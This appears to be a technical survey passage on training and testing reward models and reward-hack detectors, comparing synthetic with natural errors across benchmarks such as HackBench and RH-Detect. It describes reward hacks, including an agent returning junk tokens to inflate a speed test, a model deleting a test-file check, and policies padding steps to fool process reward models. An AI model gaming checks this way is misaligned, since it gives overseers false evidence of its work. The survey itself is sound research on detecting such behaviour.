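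A large variance in a reward model's scores is not enough either. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies. Training on the one with the largest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as well. The most useful of the four differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

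### RewardBench 2 and shared lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

In one study, 113 reward models chose among sixteen answers to each question from seven standard tests. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

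Results with PPO were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A comparable model trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model averaged 60.3, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level. The benchmark could therefore identify bad reward models but not the best of the decent ones.

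Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results when used to train a policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a version of Tulu 3. Both were trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their policy's own family.

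These experiments would probably not show whether shared lineage also makes a reward model miss the policy's mistakes. Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so a decline after that checkpoint would not affect the reported result.

They and Wen and colleagues both found selection easier to predict than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of $n$ answers moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 1.8 for sixteen answers, so the selected answers are still fairly typical of the policy.

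*RewardBench 2* also mixes natural and synthetic errors. Its wrong answers in mathematics and following precise instructions are natural. Those in the "Focus" category come from slightly altered questions, much like the training pairs in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Those about facts and safety include both kinds.

The leading reward model scored 98.4 on Focus, 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted rather than trained for the task, scored 80.5 on Focus and 89.8 on mathematics. The categories require different skills, so these scores do not measure the effect of synthetic errors. But the overall score is an unweighted average of six categories, so a reward model trained on altered questions could raise it by improving only on Focus. Focus was also among the categories that predicted best-of-n results less well, perhaps because the seven tests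 used to measure those results did not require that skill.

### Natural errors with objective labels

In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), Kamoi, Das and colleagues introduced the benchmark ReaLMistake, an early attempt to replace synthetic errors with natural ones. They designed three tasks that language models often fail and that experts can judge by objective criteria, such as whether an answer follows every instruction or contradicts the supplied text. Experts labelled 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The best language models of the time caught only a small share of the errors and did much worse than people.

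*ProcessBench* and *Hard2Verify* later applied the same idea to individual steps in mathematics. Neither contains traces of an error injector, but each is a fixed collection of mistakes by particular models. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger models suggests that such a test becomes less relevant as policies improve, so a reward model's score on GPT-4's mistakes from 2024 is weak evidence of how well it will catch the mistakes of a policy trained in 2026.

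### Why HackBench contains inserted hacks

Some errors are too rare to collect in this way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) introduced HackBench, which tests whether language models can find reward hacks in the work of AI research agents. In one hack, an agent that had to make a language model serve requests faster returned meaningless tokens during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

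The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and their hacks were of only a few types, such as making up results. Li and colleagues found 41 transcripts with natural hacks and made another 128 by inserting hacks into honest transcripts.

To insert a hack, a language model added commands of a chosen type to a transcript, then rewrote any later output that those commands would have changed. This serves the same purpose as recalculating the steps after an injected error in a proof. Two other models checked each result, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

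The detectors had to name the exact commands that made up the hack. A typical transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average $F_1$ of 64.9, a precision of 69.7% and a recall of 72.6%. GLM-5.2, the model that had inserted the hacks, came last with an $F_1$ of 32.3.

Li and colleagues report only combined scores for natural and inserted hacks, so their results don't show whether performance on inserted hacks transfers to natural ones. Claude Opus 5's average of 64.9 could come from an $F_1$ of 75 on inserted hacks and 33 on natural ones, or from 60 on inserted hacks and 80 on natural ones. Even separate scores would be imprecise, because a detection rate based on 41 transcripts can have a margin of error as large as 15 percentage points.

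The natural hacks are not a random sample either, because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts before people audited the candidates, and any hacks it missed are absent. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so the test can't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag honest work.

Other projects have had similar trouble finding natural hacks. According to *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its coding attempts before training that encouraged hacking. At that rate, finding 128 examples would take about 142,000 attempts. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning produced hacks less readily than expected, and Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks.

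*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities for hacking that a program can monitor. The agent decides whether to use them, so any hack is natural and its label is as certain as an injected error's. But the method only covers hacks that the designers anticipated, and it doesn't help if the agent never takes the opportunity.

### Eleven datasets in one benchmark

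*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and reported results for six of them. The detectors were general language models with only a prompt. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 on all 5,021 transcripts pooled.

That figure covers datasets with very different results. The four strongest detectors tested on all six datasets were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two that contain long transcripts of agents using tools. One of these is TRACE. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (2026) explains that TRACE's hacks were generated synthetically because human supervision could not supply enough examples.

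Quan and colleagues record whether the hacks in each dataset were spontaneous or produced on request, but do not give separate scores for the two kinds. One comparison is still possible because Countdown-Code, the only one of the six datasets with purely spontaneous hacks, supplied every example in their "reward tampering" category. The two best detectors with complete results classified 99.1% and 99.7% of these examples correctly, compared with about 93% overall.

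Natural errors are not always harder to find than synthetic ones, and a test that uses them can be easy if the errors are obvious and all alike. In Countdown-Code, for example, the model could earn its reward by deleting a check from a test file, and every hack in the dataset is of this kind.

Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. The table gives its AUROC on the dataset left out:

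| Dataset left out | Origin of its hacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Spontaneous | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| MALT | Both | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | On request | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Jozdien | On request | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | On request | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | On request | 0.869 | 0.729 |

In the first row, training the detector mostly on hacks produced on request raised its accuracy on spontaneous hacks from 76.0% to 96.7% at a fixed threshold. This is a small success for transfer, but the spontaneous hacks were the easy ones from Countdown-Code, which the untrained model already ranked well.

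The average AUROC over the six rows rose from 0.859 to 0.895. When the detector was trained on examples from all six datasets, its AUROC on new examples from them was 0.997. A developer who tested only on familiar datasets would expect nearly perfect detection but find it much weaker on an unfamiliar one, even though no policy had been optimised against the detector.

Training also made some of the detector's mistakes more confident. Its average log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, rose from 0.55 to 1.37 on the held-out datasets. If the developer uses the detector's probability as a reward, a hack that the detector confidently accepts earns almost the maximum.

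### The make-up of an informative test

No one seems to have shown that a fixed test can predict how well a detector trained on synthetic errors will work as a reward, but the studies above suggest what such a test should contain.

The test should include errors from the policy at the start of training, at intermediate checkpoints and at the end. In the earlier example of selection, a test built only from the starting policy would have missed the sharp fall in recall. Before any training, a developer can get a rough preview by sampling many answers to each prompt and labelling the ones that the detector scores highest. The labels have to come from a source independent of the detector, such as people or exact checks.

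The test also needs correct outputs in the same proportion as the policy produces them at each stage. Precision depends on this proportion, as the calculation for rare bugs showed, and so does the spread of the scores. Several answers to each prompt are also useful, because training compares answers to the same prompt. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, going from two answers per prompt to five raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, but with a fixed labeling budget the extra answers gave no clear benefit for PPO.

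Such a test requires many labels when errors are rare. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 wrong outputs. If one output in twenty is wrong, a developer would have to label about 7,700 outputs from each checkpoint to find that many. A developer could instead label a few hundred of the outputs that the detector accepts. This estimates the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is the most direct measure of the errors that training would reward, but it doesn't measure recall.

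A test should have separate scores for natural errors, errors produced on request and inserted errors, with the number of examples for each. A combined average can rise because the detector has become better at recognising the errors a particular injector inserts. Natural errors from other models should also have their own score, because they may differ from the policy's errors almost as much as synthetic ones do.

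Synthetic edits are still useful for diagnosis. When a detector accepts a sum with a dropped carry but rejects one with a random wrong digit, the developer learns which check is missing. A natural solution with several faults rarely shows this as clearly. Constructed probes also helped Arunkumar and colleagues predict how a policy would exploit a verifier, though not how much harm would result. As with contrast sets, a failure on these edits is more informative than a pass.

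## Ways to narrow the gap

When a test shows that the reward model misses a kind of error, a developer can improve the synthetic pairs, search for more examples that the model gets wrong, or train a second model to generate such examples. The developer can also keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, or limit optimisation so that the policy has less opportunity to exploit the errors that the reward model misses.

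### Edits in both directions, and ties

Ordinary error injection only makes answers worse, so a reward model can use any sign of editing to identify the worse answer. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, improves weak answers as well as damaging strong ones, so the edited answer can be the better or the worse one in its pair. A language model lists the attributes that should decide an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to change one of them while changing the rest as little as possible.

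A rewrite can still change an answer's length or style. To stop the reward model from relying on such differences, Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and edited, and attaches an unrelated question. Neither answer fits the new question, so the correct label is a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

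The loss on a tie is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. It therefore penalizes a reward model that scores longer answers higher whatever the question. Ties also push the reward model to take the question into account, which leading reward models barely did, according to Xu and colleagues. But a tie compares only two irrelevant answers, so it does not train the reward model to score an irrelevant answer below a relevant one.

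The Crome team trained reward models on UltraFeedback plus the new pairs, after discarding new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranked correctly and with confidence. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Bradley-Terry reward models built from Gemma-2-9B-IT. RRM is an earlier method that makes extra pairs by recombining existing questions and answers. The reWordBench test changes the wording or format of RewardBench examples without changing their meaning:

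| Reward model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Crome made the reward model less sensitive to wording, but it did not improve accuracy on UltraFeedback, whose answers are natural. Most of its gain over RRM on RewardBench came from the safety category, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. Accuracy on the difficult chat examples fell by about 3 points. Reward models trained with the tie labels did better than one trained only on the edited pairs.

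The team also used Crome to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a policy, Gemma-2-9B-IT. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's on 45% of prompts, worse on 22%, and tied on the rest. These tests contain on-policy errors, but only from a policy that had not been trained against Crome.

In one test, selecting from more answers increased compliance with harmful requests. When the ordinary reward model chose between two answers, the chosen answer complied with 32.8% of the requests. When it chose among 32, this rose to 42.1%. With Crome, the rate rose less, from 32.2% to 39.4%. Refusals of harmless requests also became rarer, which suggests that all the reward models favoured compliance in general.

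Crome calls a language model several times for each original pair, and the quality of that model affects accuracy. In a version of Crome that compares two answers directly, accuracy on reWordBench was 72.7% when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits and 67.9% when Gemma-3-27B-IT did.

### Searching for the reward model's own failures

Crome's edits follow a list of attributes, which may not include the reward model's actual weaknesses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to look for its mistakes. REFORM starts with a policy trained on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so the policy tends to write bad answers. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks one that the reward model scores highly, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a bad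 answer with a high score, which is a missed error. To find false alarms, REFORM uses a normally trained policy and picks tokens that lower the score.

For a question about how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, the search produced a refusal full of misspellings and random capitals, such as "CybeaR AttaCK". The reward model gave this refusal −1.21 and gave 2.08 to an answer that described methods of attack. The reward model failed here, but a policy would almost never write such a refusal. The labels may also be wrong, because they depend on which policy wrote the answer and nobody checked them before training.

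Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, choosing those that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the failures with corrected labels, which enlarged the training set by 10%, and retrained the reward model from scratch. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone cut its accuracy on the first dataset to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

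On average, the retrained reward models were less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more sensitive to capitalised words. All of these text edits are artificial, so the test does not show whether REFORM improves recall on natural errors. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained policies with PPO. Gemini rated the answers of the policy trained on the retrained reward model as slightly less harmful, and they were about as readable as before. The runs used early stopping, so they are weak evidence about the effects of longer optimisation.

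Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, measured how much of a weakness remains after this kind of repair. They searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong and raised its score. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, almost all of the successful edits added harmless-looking steps after a wrong answer, which raises the average step score. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

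$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

Suppose a solution has three steps that each score 0.9 and a wrong step that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.7. Adding four steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.825, although the mistake is still there.

Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the reward model on exploits from half of the problems, then searched for exploits again in the other half. The share of problems with an exploit fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%. The largest score gain from an exploit fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size. Exploits from a random search repaired the reward model as well as those from their more elaborate search, which suggests that this kind of repair can take little compute.

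They also point out that the worst remaining failure can still be severe after most failures have been repaired. In a simulation with 576 kinds of failure, repairing 96% of them reduced the maximum severity only to 62% of its original value. Optimisation makes this worse because it pushes the policy towards whichever failure earns the most reward.

### Training a generator of errors with the detector

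REFORM searches for failures once. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, keep the search going by training two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. One copy, the generator, rewrites a correct step from a solution to a MATH problem. The other is a process reward model, which judges whether the step is correct and earns 1 point for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's reward is:

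- 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it
- 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it
- −1 if the step is still correct.

The reward model and the generator are trained alternately. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct, and the other half are errors from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions are included so that the reward model can still catch errors it has already learned to detect.

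The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem asks for the chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll of a die whose faces change after the first roll. The correct answer is 2/9. At first, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rule for changing them. By step 3,000 it calculated the chance of a 2 correctly in each of the two cases, but then took their plain average even though the cases were not equally likely, which gives 1/4.

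A program checks whether each new step is wrong by comparing it with the original. It requires similar wording and then tests whether the numbers and algebra still agree. The generator might learn to exploit any mistakes the program makes. If the program treats some harmless changes as errors, a good reward model will accept those changes, and the generator will earn rewards for making more of them.

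Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model on other models' natural errors by using it to guide GPT-OSS and Gemma models as they solved problems step by step. They compared it with ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on solutions from a search procedure. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points, but its scores for individual benchmarks give an average gain of about 2.3. On OlympiadBench, the gain was 4 to 6 points for every model. On MATH500, whose problems most resemble the training data, the new reward model was no better than ReST-MCTS. It also agreed best with human labels on part of PRM800K, which is further evidence that it can catch natural errors.

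The team then trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved with each kind of reward:

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Correct final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

Among the studies here, this comparison comes closest to training the same policy against two reward models, one trained on synthetic errors and the other on natural errors. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B. The model trained on synthetic errors gave the better result, but the two reward models also differed in their labeling and training methods, so the source of the errors may not explain the difference. The final scores also do not show whether the policy would have begun to exploit the reward model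 in a longer run.

The reward model still missed some kinds of natural error. It accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate in sign. The team suspects that the generator rarely produced such errors. An adversarial generator can thus leave out types of error, just as a fixed set of rules can. Its training also does not reward it for making errors as often as the policy does, or in the same places.

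Training took 72 GPU hours, a modest increase over the 60 for ReST-MCTS. Using a larger generator helped more than using a larger reward model, perhaps because the larger generator produced a wider range of errors.

### Updating the detector on the policy's answers

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to train the detector on the policy's own errors and retrain it as the policy changes. Labelling every step of fresh solutions would cost too much, so the PRIME method derives step scores from a label for the final answer (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*).

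The reward model in PRIME is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the score of an answer $y$ depends on how its probability differs from the one given by a fixed reference model:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The second form follows because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$. Training raises the total for answers with a correct result and lowers it for the others. Each term of the sum is then one token's score. If $\pi_\phi$ gives a token half the probability that the reference model does, the token's score is $-0.69\beta$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, found that adding step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve results further.

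In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several answers to each problem and a program checks the results. The reward model trains on these checked answers, and the policy then trains on a combination of the reward model's score for each token and the result of the program's check. The reward model needs no training beforehand, because it can start as a copy of the policy. Compared with training on the program's checks alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics.

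Cui and colleagues also compared updated reward models with fixed ones and concluded that the updates were key to PRIME's success. However, the fixed model, EurusPRM, was relatively weak. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench scores of about 31 for its two versions, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A better fixed model might have remained useful for longer, although Tiwari and colleagues found that policies can exploit Qwen's models too. PRIME's policy also had less to gain from exploiting the token scores, because the program checked every final answer.

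That check is possible in mathematics because the developer can compare the policy's result with a known answer, and in programming because the developer can run tests. An essay, a medical explanation or a research plan has no answer key, and two good ones may have little in common. The developer then needs people to grade new outputs throughout training, or another learned judge, in which case each update would train the reward model to miss the same errors as that judge. Even in mathematics, a solution can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and in ProcessBench, about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers did so.

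A reward model trained on fresh outputs from the policy can still fail if there are too few of them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentPRM, which alternates over three rounds between training a process reward model on the policy's attempts and training the policy on that model's scores. When the reward model was trained on only 10,000 attempts, compared with 70,000 in other runs, its scores kept rising while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell.

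Step labels estimated by completing a solution many times from each step can also get worse as the policy improves, because a stronger policy more often repairs an earlier mistake. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find the completions that corrected an earlier step, and stopped counting those completions as evidence that the step was right. This raised a reward model's average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Letting the reward model revise labels that differed strongly from its own predictions raised the score to 57.4. The solutions were the same throughout, so a developer with natural errors and poor labels may gain more from correcting the labels than from adding synthetic errors.

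Newer methods extend implicit rewards to agents and to questions that require several linked facts, according to *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge process reward models by their effect on the policy's learning. Its method, PRISM, trains the reward model to rank steps against one another, so precise step labels matter less. PRISM also adds difficult wrong examples without new human labels.

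When outputs are hard to grade, one possible compromise is to inject errors into the policy's current answers. Hong and colleagues did this in *Cooper*, and it prevented the collapse they had seen with a fixed reward model. The method still requires a way to identify correct answers before adding errors, but people may find it easier to approve some good outputs than to locate every mistake in bad ones.

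### Penalties, ensembles and early stopping

A developer can also leave the detector as it is and use a KL penalty or early stopping to limit how far the policy moves, though neither changes which errors the detector misses.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues reduced over-optimisation by using the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose five detectors each independently miss 5% of errors of a certain kind. If an answer must be accepted by all five, only about three such errors in ten million will pass. But if all five were trained on errors from the same injector and none checks carries, every dropped carry will still pass. Requiring agreement also causes more false alarms. If each detector independently rejects 5% of correct answers, the ensemble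 rejects 23%.

Later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?* (2024), confirmed that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used disagreement within an ensemble to find adversarial examples, then trained on them. This can repair a blind spot, but it can't reveal errors that every member of the ensemble accepts.

How a developer combines step scores also affects what a policy can exploit. PURE, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), avoids adding up the scores of future steps, because a sum lets the policy gain from steps with mistakenly high scores. Shihab and Afrin found 44 successful edits when they averaged the step scores and only one when they used the lowest score. But using the lowest score also has a weakness, as the one-sentence answers in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment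 showed.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes both kinds of exploit in policies trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the policy wrote more and more steps, and the reward model caught few of the mistakes in these long solutions. Under another rule, which had no penalty for the number of steps, the policy put everything into one step. But with a suitable combination of format rules and rewards, a policy trained with the process reward model did better than one trained with known answers.

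Early stopping depends on noticing a problem in time. In one *ScalePRM* run, a policy trained on a reward model that scores whole answers progressed smoothly for 400 steps and then suddenly collapsed. Besides answer length, Gadetsky and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the starting policy, which takes almost no compute to measure. Neither measures whether the reasoning is getting worse, so the developer still needs independent labels for some recent outputs.

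### The remedies compared

The table compares the remedies by the five differences between synthetic errors and a policy's own errors: missing types of error, wrong frequencies, unrealistic contexts, a wrong ratio of bad outputs to good ones, and traces left by the generator.

| Remedy | Differences it addresses | Evidence on natural errors | Evidence from training a policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
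| Better pairs (Crome) | Traces, some missing types | Better choices among a fixed policy's answers, but no gain on UltraFeedback | None | Several model calls per pair |
| Search for failures (REFORM) | Some missing types | Accuracy on ordinary pairs about the same or slightly lower | Slightly less harmful answers in PPO runs with early stopping | A search and full retraining |
| Adversarial generator | Missing types, partly contexts | Better guidance for other models, closer agreement with human labels | Higher accuracy than with ReST-MCTS or final-answer rewards | A second model and a reliable check of its errors |
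| Updates on the policy's answers (PRIME) | All five, if the labels are right | Natural errors supply all the training data | Better results than with final-answer rewards alone | A correct label for every new answer |
| Limits on optimisation | None | No change in what a single detector catches | Less exploitation, or a later start to it | Some lost improvement, more false alarms with ensembles |

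Only regular updates automatically follow the policy's changing mix of errors. With the other methods for changing the training data, the developer has to set the frequency of each error and the share of wrong outputs separately. A second phase of training on real errors, as in the bug-detection experiments, can correct some of the mismatch between the training data and the policy's errors, but a fixed collection of real errors doesn't change with the policy.
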